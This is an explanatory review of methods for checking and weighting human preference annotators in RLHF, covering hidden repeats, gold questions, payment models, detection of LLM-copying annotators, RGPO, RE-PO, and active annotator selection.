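| Hidden repeat, δ = 0.02 | 99% | 89% | 57 |
| Hidden repeat, δ = 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 200 |

Liu and colleagues made a similar calculation for the expert check using four real preference datasets. On three, an expert would have to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to keep the error rates reasonable. On the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner, far fewer were enough. These numbers are optimistic because the calculation assumes the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. An expert who can give only a personal opinion needs to inspect more labels.

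If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, having experts check several hundred of them each week is impractical. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check them. By contrast, 57 hidden repeats would add about 6% to the annotator's work.

However, this advantage depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 in their main payment calculations, which means a careful person gives the same answer 99% of the time. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer only 68% of the time. If they were always careful, δ would be 0.64, and the test in the table would take about 1,900 repeats. An expert check would then need fewer labels wherever people split 90 to 10. The repeat test was small, but it suggests that a project should measure δ before relying on repeats.

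If the repeats come too soon, an annotator may remember the first answer and give it again, even if it was a random guess. The formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times they see a comparison or careless both times. If someone who is careful 80% of the time instead lapses independently on each viewing, both viewings are careful only 64% of the time, and the formula would estimate η at 64% instead of 80%.

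### Gold questions that look like ordinary ones

An expert check needs far fewer labels when nearly everyone would choose the same answer, which is the argument for using gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for choosing them. The answers should be nearly certain, and the questions should look like the rest of the work, because annotators who recognise them can be careful on those questions alone.

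To find gold questions, the team scored comparisons with an existing reward model and kept those on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tested, when they kept the most confident tenth of comparisons, the model's choices matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. A person can then remove any doubtful comparisons. The team recommends using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a smaller set.

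They tested the second rule with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

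| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven questions, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Written instruction to choose an answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, people who passed the gold questions were more accurate on the other questions, and the gap was 4.1 points larger when the gold questions looked ordinary. With 45 people answering seven questions each, the standard error of that 4.1-point difference would be at least 5 points, however many people failed. The result fits the team's argument, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

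Two questions are also a weak test of any individual. Someone who flips a coin every time has a 25% chance of passing both, and someone who is careful 80% of the time and guesses otherwise has about an 81% chance. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show whether the people who passed were careful on difficult ones.

Choosing gold questions with a reward model can also bias the set. If the model tends to give longer answers higher scores, the longer answer may be marked as correct in many of the questions it is most confident about. Anyone checking the candidate questions should therefore look for such patterns across the whole set, as well as for mistakes in single questions.

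### Paying for measured quality

Both papers are about how a company should pay annotators when it can't see how careful they are. They use a principal–agent model, a standard tool in economics. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then decides how much care to take, weighing the pay against the effort.

The measurements are noisy, so a careful annotator can lose money through bad luck. If annotators dislike risk, the company has to pay them more on average to make the job worth taking. This leaves it worse off than if it could observe their care directly, and Liu and colleagues calculated how fast that loss shrinks as the company checks more labels:

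- With a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked labels.
- With pay that rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. No other payment rule can do better than this rate.

Going from 100 checked labels to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with a bonus, and to 25% with pay that follows the score. The bonus does worse because, when extra checks make the score more precise, annotators can reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold, so some risk of failing remains.

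The gold-question paper extends the result for bonuses to a wider range of statistical tests. It also points out that the bonus's threshold lets the company aim for a particular level of care, whereas pay that follows the score gives it less control over how careful annotators are.

A more informative check helps under either rule. If annotators are careful 80% of the time and pay follows the score, an expert check on comparisons where people split 90 to 10 would need four to five times as many checked labels as hidden repeats with δ = 0.02, but only about a quarter as many as hidden repeats with δ = 0.64.

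These results are mathematical. The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it did not test whether bonuses make people more careful. Evidence from other kinds of labelling suggests modest effects, such as the 3% gain in accuracy that Laux and colleagues found.

In the model, annotators also choose only how often to be careful. Real annotators could look for easier ways to get a good score, and if the company pays for consistency, the easiest is to follow a simple rule.

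### The annotator who always prefers the longer answer

Someone who always chooses the longer answer passes every hidden repeat without reading either answer. The table compares this person with three others, assuming that the expert prefers the longer answer in 60% of comparisons and that the shorter answer is correct in half of the gold questions.

| Annotator | Same answer on a repeat | Same answer with the order swapped | Agrees with the expert | Right on gold questions |
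|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, people split 70 to 30 | 99% if δ = 0.02 | 99% | 58% | about 99% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |

Swapping the order of the answers exposes the person who always chooses the first one, but not the person who chooses the longer one. That person would even score slightly higher than the careful annotator on the expert check. Only the gold questions reveal the problem, and only because the project made sure that the longer answer was often wrong. If the longer answer had been correct in 90% of the gold questions, this annotator would have scored 90% on them.

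Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of consistency checks in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process described above.) They would test whether people give similar answers at different times, when the wording changes but not the meaning, when the order changes, and across several items that involve the same value. They are concerned that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, as decades of survey research have found.

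They looked for signs of this in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request is. When an annotator rated two requests with the same meaning, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

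Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise that averages out. They may be right, but some of the link between consistency and high ratings could come from people who give every request 100, since they are perfectly consistent and have the highest possible average. The verdicts after filtering therefore aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

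It also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted little or none of their inconsistency, so a company could not have avoided the inconsistent annotators by screening for those traits when hiring.

None of the four checks would catch the person who chooses by length, because that rule gives the same result whatever the day, order or wording. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". They suggest finding such people by interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or by using statistical tests for groups that interpret the same item differently. A project could also compare how often each person chooses the longer answer with how often others do on the same items.

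### Annotators who submit a language model's answers

Annotators can also ask a language model which answer is better and submit its choice as their own. The company would then be paying for human judgment but training its new model on an existing model's choices.

The best recent evidence about how often this happens concerns written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that came from a language model. The most common clues were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. The paper also cites earlier estimates that about 30% to 40% of workers use language models for written tasks.

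These figures may not apply to preference comparisons, which take less effort than writing. But copying would be harder to notice in comparisons, because a choice between A and B has no writing style.

Even honest annotators can pass on a model's preferences if they see its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often accepted them, so their labels moved towards the model's. They also felt more confident but weren't any faster.

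Someone who copies a capable model's answers would probably pass all the checks described so far. The model usually gives the same answer to a repeated question and rarely misses a gold question that nearly everyone gets right. An expert check may not help either. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's choices on one set of preference comparisons were more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other.

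Their solution is to have the company label the comparisons with a language model too, and then measure how well annotators agree beyond what that model can explain. The method works in three steps:

1. Sort the comparisons by the company model's answer, so that all those where it chose A are together.
2. Within each group, count how often an annotator agrees with a colleague on the same comparison.
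3. Subtract how often the two would agree if their answers came from different comparisons in the group.

Suppose the company's model chose A on 100 comparisons, and careful people choose A on 70% of them. Two careful people might agree on 80% of these comparisons, because both notice when the model is wrong. If their answers came from different comparisons, they would agree only 58% of the time, so each scores 0.22, the difference between the two rates. An annotator who copies the model always says A, and scores zero because they agree with a careful colleague 70% of the time whether or not the answers come from the same comparison.

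Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, each labeled by four people. They replaced up to 20% of the annotators with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, and others with simulated ones that answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Here, AUC is the probability that a method scores a real annotator above a simulated one.

| Method | Average AUC | AUC in the worst tenth of tests |
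|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement with other annotators | 0.65 | 0.40 or lower |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.68 | 0.41 or lower |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.70 | 0.43 or lower |
| Agreement beyond the company's model | 0.85 | 0.77 or lower |

An AUC below 0.5 means a method tends to rank cheats above real annotators. Dawid and Skene's method does badly when many people copy the same model, because it treats their shared answers as independent evidence. The same problem could affect methods that weight preference data by reliability estimated from several people's votes.

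The new method works best when the company uses the same model as the people who copy, but the company may not know which model that is. Two different models can agree in ways that a third model doesn't explain, which makes copying look like human judgment. The method can also miss people who read the answers themselves but combine their own view with a model's. And it can penalise honest annotators whose tastes happen to match the model's, because it gives no credit for agreeing with the model. In the tests, some real annotators scored below the average cheat.

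The results also come from GPT-4 and smaller models. The score depends on careful people noticing things that the company's model misses. If newer models predict human preferences more accurately, the score will have less of this extra agreement to measure, and the company will need more labels from each person to tell a careful annotator from one who copies.

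## Weighting preference data by annotator reliability: RGPO

Once a company has bought its preference comparisons, it can no longer screen the annotators or change their pay, but it can still decide how much each comparison counts in training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to people's votes on pairs of answers.

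RGPO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without building a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model. Ordinary DPO weights every pair equally, so an answer that won by 3 votes to 2 counts as much as one that won 5 to 0.

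### From votes to weights

RGPO has five steps:

1. **Convert the votes.** Each vote becomes "first answer better", "tie" or "second answer better". If annotators scored the two answers separately, RGPO compares the scores.
2. **Fit the confusion matrices.** EM estimates a three-by-three matrix for each annotator and the probability of each true preference for each pair.
3. **Score the annotators.** An annotator's score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which contains the probabilities of recognising each of the three true preferences.
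4. **Label the pairs.** Each pair gets its most probable true preference. RGPO drops the pairs it labels as ties, because DPO needs a winner.
5. **Weight the pairs.** Pairs on which reliable annotators agree get more weight in training.

The last step ignores tie votes. Let P be the first answer's share of the remaining votes, with each vote counted in proportion to the annotator's score. Then

entropy = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

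consistency = 1 − entropy

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(consistency / λ))

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1, and λ, which sets how quickly it rises, is 1 in the main experiments. For equally reliable annotators, the formulas give:

| Vote | Entropy | Consistency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
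| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Consistency can't be negative, so the weight never falls below one half. A completely disputed pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one. In one of the paper's examples, four people compared answers to "What are good ways to keep my food warm?" and split 2 to 2. RGPO labelled the first answer as the winner and kept the pair. If all four annotators had scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the pair's weight was at most 0.52.

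The annotators' scores have little effect on these weights. Suppose the three people in the majority of a 3-to-2 vote have scores of 0.5 and the two in the minority have scores of 0.8. The minority then has 52% of the weighted vote, but the pair's weight changes only from 0.51 to 0.50. Reliability matters more in the labelling step, where the full confusion matrices can reverse a majority.

Because tie votes are ignored, a pair where two people prefer the first answer and two call it a tie has a consistency of 1, the same as a pair with a 4-to-0 vote. It gets the full weight of 0.88 unless the labelling step drops it as a tie.

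### How reliable the annotators looked

The main dataset was MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of answers labelled by 227 people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowd workers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair. Huang and colleagues used only the judgments of helpfulness.

The annotators' average score was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Because there are three possible answers, anyone whose votes don't depend on the true preference scores one third. For example, someone who always votes "tie" recognises every tie and no preferences, which gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance.

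The score gives ties as much weight as each of the two preferences, so it differs from accuracy. An annotator who picks the better answer 90% of the time when there is one, but never votes "tie", scores (0.9 + 0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60, which is below the MultiPref average. An annotator who picks the better answer only 60% of the time but recognises 90% of ties scores 0.70. RGPO ranks the second annotator higher, although it trains only on pairs with a winner.

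A few annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues traced most of these scores to people who had labelled very few pairs, so the scores are weak evidence of how good those people were. Suppose an annotator has a 65% chance of recognising each kind of true preference and labels three pairs, one of each kind. Even if EM estimates the true preferences perfectly, the annotator has a 28% chance of getting at most one right and scoring no better than a guesser, and a 27% chance of getting all three right and scoring a perfect 1.

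This happens because the scores are point estimates. A prior would keep both nearer the middle. If the prior added three imaginary correct votes and one of each wrong vote for every true preference, the annotator with one right answer would score 0.56 and the one with three would score 0.67. The harm in RGPO is limited because annotators who gave few labels affect few pairs.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, gives weaker evidence about individuals. Huang and colleagues report six annotators with scores from 0.479 to 0.699 and a mean of 0.617. But *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identities. RGPO used each rating's position in the list instead, so everyone whose rating came first counted as one annotator.

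If the order were random, each position would contain a similar mix of people and get a similar score. Huang and colleagues found that the positions differ, for example in how high the ratings are and how far apart the two answers' ratings tend to be. This shows some pattern in the order, but the people may not be the cause. Some pairs have more ratings than others, so the later positions cover only the pairs with more ratings, and those pairs may be harder.

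### What RGPO did for the language models

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO doesn't need a copy of the starting model, and IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally and dropped ties.

The table shows the results on MultiPref. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for a preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts.

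| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, IPO | 42.04% | 42.94% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.82% | 51.95% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.09% | 80.05% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, IPO | 54.56% | 55.82% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

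RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all twelve comparisons across both datasets. The gains were 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points with DPO and IPO, and 2.8 to 11.7 points with SimPO.

RGPO's largest gains came on HelpSteer2, where they mostly recovered losses caused by ordinary training. Ordinary SimPO training on that dataset cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than with no training. Untrained Qwen also had a higher length-controlled win rate than any of the three versions trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO.

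### Better labels or better weights

RGPO changes both the labels and the weights, and Huang and colleagues tested each change separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote, equal weights | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, RGPO's weights | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| EM labels, equal weights | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| EM labels, RGPO's weights | 38.30% | 46.6% |

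Most of the gain came from the EM labels, which added 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. Weighting then added another 0.8 and 1.2 points. Without the EM labels, weighting barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score and lowered the Arena-Hard score.

Even the small gain from weighting is doubtful. Setting λ to 3 makes the weights nearly equal, between 0.50 and 0.66, yet it gave the best length-controlled win rate of the six values tested, 39.08%. The other five ranged from 36.07% to 38.30% with no steady trend, so adjusting λ alone changed the result by as much as the whole method did. Using the consistency itself as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs zero weight, produced 35.54%, no better than ordinary DPO. The paper lists a single random seed, and repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is chance.

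The gain from the EM labels may come from leaving out disputed pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. EM labelled 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% for the simple vote, so RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Training time per epoch also fell by 19%, as expected with 19% fewer pairs.

Huang and colleagues partly checked this by removing votes that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses. This gave 36.08% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, where the gain was about half of RGPO's. But it removed only 4% of the votes. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the narrowest vote margins regardless of who cast the votes.

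### One hidden preference per pair

RGPO assumes that each pair has one true, unobserved preference. Huang and colleagues say this hidden preference is a statistical way to combine conflicting votes and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. That is a reasonable defence of the labels, since a company training one model has to choose which answer to favour.

The defence works less well for the annotators' scores. Someone who prefers shorter answers than most people will get a lower score, however carefully they read. This could affect many votes, because *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that filters designed for tasks with a single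 right answer often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

Huang and colleagues also say that the scores allow for difficulty, so that people who labelled many ambiguous pairs aren't unfairly penalised, but this is only partly true. Suppose an annotator labelled only pairs for which EM gives each answer a 50% chance of being the better one. If they never vote "tie", their estimated probabilities of recognising the two preferences will average 50%, however careful they are, while an annotator with clearer pairs can score much higher.

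### Other ways to use annotators' identities

A single label gives very little evidence of whether it is a mistake. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how well anyone could tell a correct label from a reversed one if both were equally likely beforehand. Even someone who knew what share of people prefer each answer would be wrong 10% of the time on a pair where 90% agree, and 40% of the time where 60% agree. Their method weights each comparison without using the annotator's identity. Knowing who gave each label makes it possible to combine evidence from all of an annotator's labels, an average of 184 per person on MultiPref.

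RGPO also needs several votes on each pair, which most projects don't have. The closest rival, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), needs only one, because it checks each label against the language model it is training. If p is the model's probability that the labelled answer really is better and η is the annotator's reliability, then

P(label is correct) = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives the labelled answer a 20% chance of being better. The label then has a 69% chance of being correct if the annotator is 90% reliable, and a 27% chance if the annotator is 60% reliable. RE-PO uses these probabilities as training targets instead of treating the labelled answer as the definite winner. It then moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability towards the average probability that their labels are correct.

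On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gain for Llama is larger than RGPO's 2.8 points, but the training set-ups differed. Neither method was compared with a version that estimates one shared reliability for all 227 people. RE-PO's best-known result, a gain of 7.0 points for Mistral, came from a dataset without annotator identities, so it isn't evidence that identities help. The gain was also that large only when the starting reliability was 0.9. With the three other starting values that Cao and colleagues tried, it was between 2.4 and 2.9 points.

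RE-PO's reliability estimates for most of the same 227 people were close to 1, whereas RGPO's averaged 0.646, partly because RE-PO has no separate score for recognising ties. Another reason is that when the model rates two answers equally, p is 0.5 and RE-PO's formula returns η. Labels on close pairs therefore leave an annotator's reliability near its starting value, while in RGPO disagreement on such pairs lowers the annotator's score. Neither method's scores measure the share of labels a person got right.

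In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) estimate how careful each chatbot user is without using repeated votes or gold questions. They show users pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people choose the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, then over 50 pairs a careful user should choose it about 37 times, and someone who flips a coin about 25 times. They also use a prior, such as a Beta distribution, for how careful users are.

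In a test with 400 simulated users, keeping only the 80% who seemed most careful raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference. The simulated users behaved as the method assumes, but the method would misclassify a real user who likes the weaker model's style as careless.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator a trust value that can be negative, so that the votes of someone who is consistently wrong count in reverse. In synthetic tests where reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, the method correctly identified which way the votes should count about 99% of the time. The paper also reports tests on simulated control tasks, but none on language models. RGPO would give a consistently wrong annotator a score near zero, although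 its labelling step could still use the reversed votes.

Another option is to weight annotators by how consistent they are with themselves, which doesn't penalise unusual tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a score based on their four consistency checks. They consider using either the average of the four results or the lowest, and the lowest would heavily penalise failing any one check. Someone who always prefers the longer answer would still get full weight, because they would pass all four checks.

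All these methods work with labels that a company already has, and none of them is a way to choose whom to ask next. A company could use RGPO's scores to assign its next batch of comparisons, but it should add a prior first.

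## Choosing which person to ask when training a reward model

RGPO weights labels that people have already given. A project that is still collecting comparisons can also choose who makes each one. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that it is sometimes better to ask someone who makes more mistakes, because people's mistakes can show how much better one answer is than another.

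### The rationality parameter

The usual formula for training a reward model treats everyone as equally reliable. A common extension gives each annotator a rationality parameter, β (beta):

P(annotator chooses A) = sigmoid(β × d)

Here d is the value of answer A minus the value of answer B. In this model, all annotators have the same values and differ only in how closely their choices follow those values. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Annotators with β above zero make more mistakes when the two answers are close in value.

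| | Chooses the better answer if d = 0.2 | Chooses the better answer if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 55% | 88% |
| β = 5 | 73% | 99.995% |

### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 2 points, and 100 people with β = 1 compare them. About 88 will choose A. Researchers who know these people's β can estimate from the 88% that the gap is about 2 points, with a standard error of 0.3. If the 100 people have β = 5 instead, they will almost certainly all choose A. The researchers can then rule out a gap of less than about 0.7 points, but they can't tell whether the gap is 2 points or 20.

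Fisher information measures how much a label narrows down an unknown quantity. Let p be the probability of choosing A. A small increase in d raises p by β × p × (1 − p) times as much, and the variance of a single choice is p × (1 − p). Squaring the first expression and dividing by the second gives the information that one comparison provides about d:

information = β² × p × (1 − p)

After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(n × information).

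| | Information from β = 1 | Information from β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious case, d = 2 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Close case, d = 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.9 |

In the close case, one label from the more reliable annotator is as informative as about 20 from the less reliable one. The advantage reverses in the obvious case, where one label from the less reliable annotator is as informative as more than 90 from the more reliable one, because a near-perfect judge's labels show only which answer is better, while an erratic judge's labels also show how much better it is.

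For a given pair, the information is greatest when β × d is about 2.4, where the annotator chooses the better answer about 92% of the time. A more reliable annotator is therefore the better choice only up to that accuracy.

### When the size of the gap matters

If a project needs to know only which answer is better, the best choice is always the annotator with the highest β. But the size of the reward gap between the answers, d, affects how much reinforcement learning changes a language model. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 1, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of giving answer A instead of B by e^d. A gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4.

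Even then, less reliable annotators may seldom be the best choice for comparing chatbot answers. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all their comparisons were equally hard, each person chose the better answer about 84% of the time, which is below 92%. Some pairs are much easier, but a project can also learn about the size of a gap by asking reliable annotators how much better one answer is, or by having them compare each answer with a third one of intermediate quality.

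### A simulation with 21 annotators

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the values it is trying to learn. It calculates how accurate this distribution is likely to be after one more answer from each annotator, then asks the annotator whose answer should improve it most. Reliable annotators are usually best when the distribution is wide, because they quickly settle which option is better, but once that is fairly clear, less reliable annotators can be more useful.

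In a simulation, 21 annotators whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4 compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. In runs of 100 questions, repeated with 100 different sets of true values, the algorithm learned the values more accurately than the simpler rules of always asking the most rational annotator, always asking someone with β = 1, or choosing at random. The most informative β fell as the algorithm learned.

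The set-up favoured less rational annotators because the differences between restaurants were so large. With the ranges Barnett and colleagues used, two restaurants typically differed by about 30 points. Even an annotator with β = 0.2 would pick the better restaurant in such a pair more than 99% of the time, so the most rational annotators made almost no mistakes to learn from.

### Knowing β, and making the right kind of mistake

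Barnett and colleagues assume that the project already knows each annotator's β. Choices alone are enough to estimate only β × d, where d is the gap in points between the two answers. Someone who chooses A 88% of the time could have β = 1 and be comparing answers 2 points apart, or have β = 5 and be comparing answers 0.4 points apart. If a project assumes β = 1 for annotators whose β is really 0.5, it will estimate every gap at half its true size.

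The result also depends on people making fewer mistakes as the gap grows. In the earlier coin-flip model, someone who is careful 80% of the time chooses an obviously better answer about 90% of the time, however large the gap is. A project that assumes β = 1 would estimate the gap at 2.2 points, whether the true gap was 5 or 50.

Systematic errors are worse still, because a low β would model them as random. If an annotator likes long answers, for example, their mistakes will make long answers look closer in value to better short ones than they are.

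### Acting or asking: active teacher selection

An AI system that is already in use also has to decide whether a question is worth asking at all. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, studied this with what they call a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees what each one pays. In the hidden version, the learner sees which item it gets but not what the item is worth. At each step it can do one of two things:

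- choose an option, which produces a random item whose hidden value counts towards the learner's total
- pay a named annotator to say which of two items is better

The learner tries to maximize the total value minus the cost of asking, with later steps counting for less. The active teacher selection algorithm (ATS) keeps a probability distribution over the items' values and over what each option tends to produce. It simulates many sequences of future actions and takes the action with the highest expected total. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm looks only one answer ahead and never has to decide between asking and acting.

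The main test simulated a system that recommends conferences to a student. Each conference produces a different mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, and three professors can say which type is more relevant. For example, the three types might be worth 8, 5 and 1 points.

| Conference | Mix of papers | Average value | Average value if application papers are worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% application, 20% theory | 6.6 | 5.0 |
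| ICML | 20% application, 80% benchmark | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The order of the three types is the same in both cases, but the best conference changes, so a system given only the order could not choose the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this problem 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. ATS earned more than baselines that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then settled on one conference. It also learned the values more accurately. When each question went to a random professor instead of one chosen by ATS, the system earned less and typically recommended all three conferences about equally often.

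This is good evidence for avoiding people who guess, but it hardly tests whether moderately unreliable annotators are useful. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. With β = 0.01, a professor comparing a paper worth 8 points with one worth 1 is right only 52% of the time. Telling a gap of 3 points from a gap of 1 would take about 100,000 of this professor's comparisons. The baselines also had to learn from this professor, which put them at a disadvantage.

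In a second simulation, the "annotators" were a $1.20 symptom survey, a $42 antigen test and a $62 laboratory test for COVID-19, and the system had to find the better of two vaccines. ATS found it while running few tests. A rule that assigned vaccines at random and never tested anyone learned nothing about which vaccine was better, but it earned a slightly higher total. By its own measure, ATS seems to have spent more on tests than they were worth.

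Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate relative values of β by asking everyone about the same pair. If one annotator chooses A 73% of the time and another 88%, the log-odds are 1 and 2, so the second has twice the β of the first. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to identify a guesser but too large to distinguish 0.8 from 1. The method also needs each person to answer the same question many times, so people remembering their earlier answers is a problem here too.

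ATS currently works only for small problems because it must track every combination of possible values. A reward model for chatbot answers has thousands or billions of parameters, so ATS would need a much rougher approximation to handle one.

### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method for reward models of this kind. The method takes a language model's internal description of each answer, a list of a few thousand numbers, and learns a weight for each number. It also gives each annotator a separate β for each type of question, so it can treat the same person as reliable on law and unreliable on music.

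The method uses D-optimal design, a standard way to plan experiments. At any point in the project, many sets of weights are consistent with the labels so far, and the plausible ones form a region shaped like a stretched ball. D-optimal design chooses the comparison and annotator that should shrink the volume of this region most. For one additional label, that means choosing the highest value of

β² × p × (1 − p) × current uncertainty about the gap

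The first part is the information formula from above, calculated with the estimated gap. The uncertainty is the variance of that estimate, so the method favours comparisons unlike those already labelled. After each answer, it updates the weights and rescores every combination.

Suppose a lawyer has β = 4 on legal questions and 1 on cooking, while a cook has β = 1 on legal questions and 3 on cooking.

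| Comparison | Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Score for the lawyer | Score for the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | 2 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Cookery question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The method would select the cook to answer the cookery question. If only the legal question were available, it would still select the cook, because the lawyer's answer would be predictable. Liu and colleagues infer from their version of this result that projects shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges to compare answers about law. That advice is risky because someone without legal training may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. This error is systematic, whereas the formula assumes random errors.

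### What dual selection gained

In simulations with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, choosing both annotators and comparisons at random left an average distance of 3.30 between the estimated and true weights. Using the method to choose only the annotators reduced the distance to 2.16, using it to choose only the comparisons reduced it to 1.48, and using it to choose both reduced it to 1.25. The method still worked when the values of β in the selection step were too high, but Liu and colleagues did not test values that were too low.

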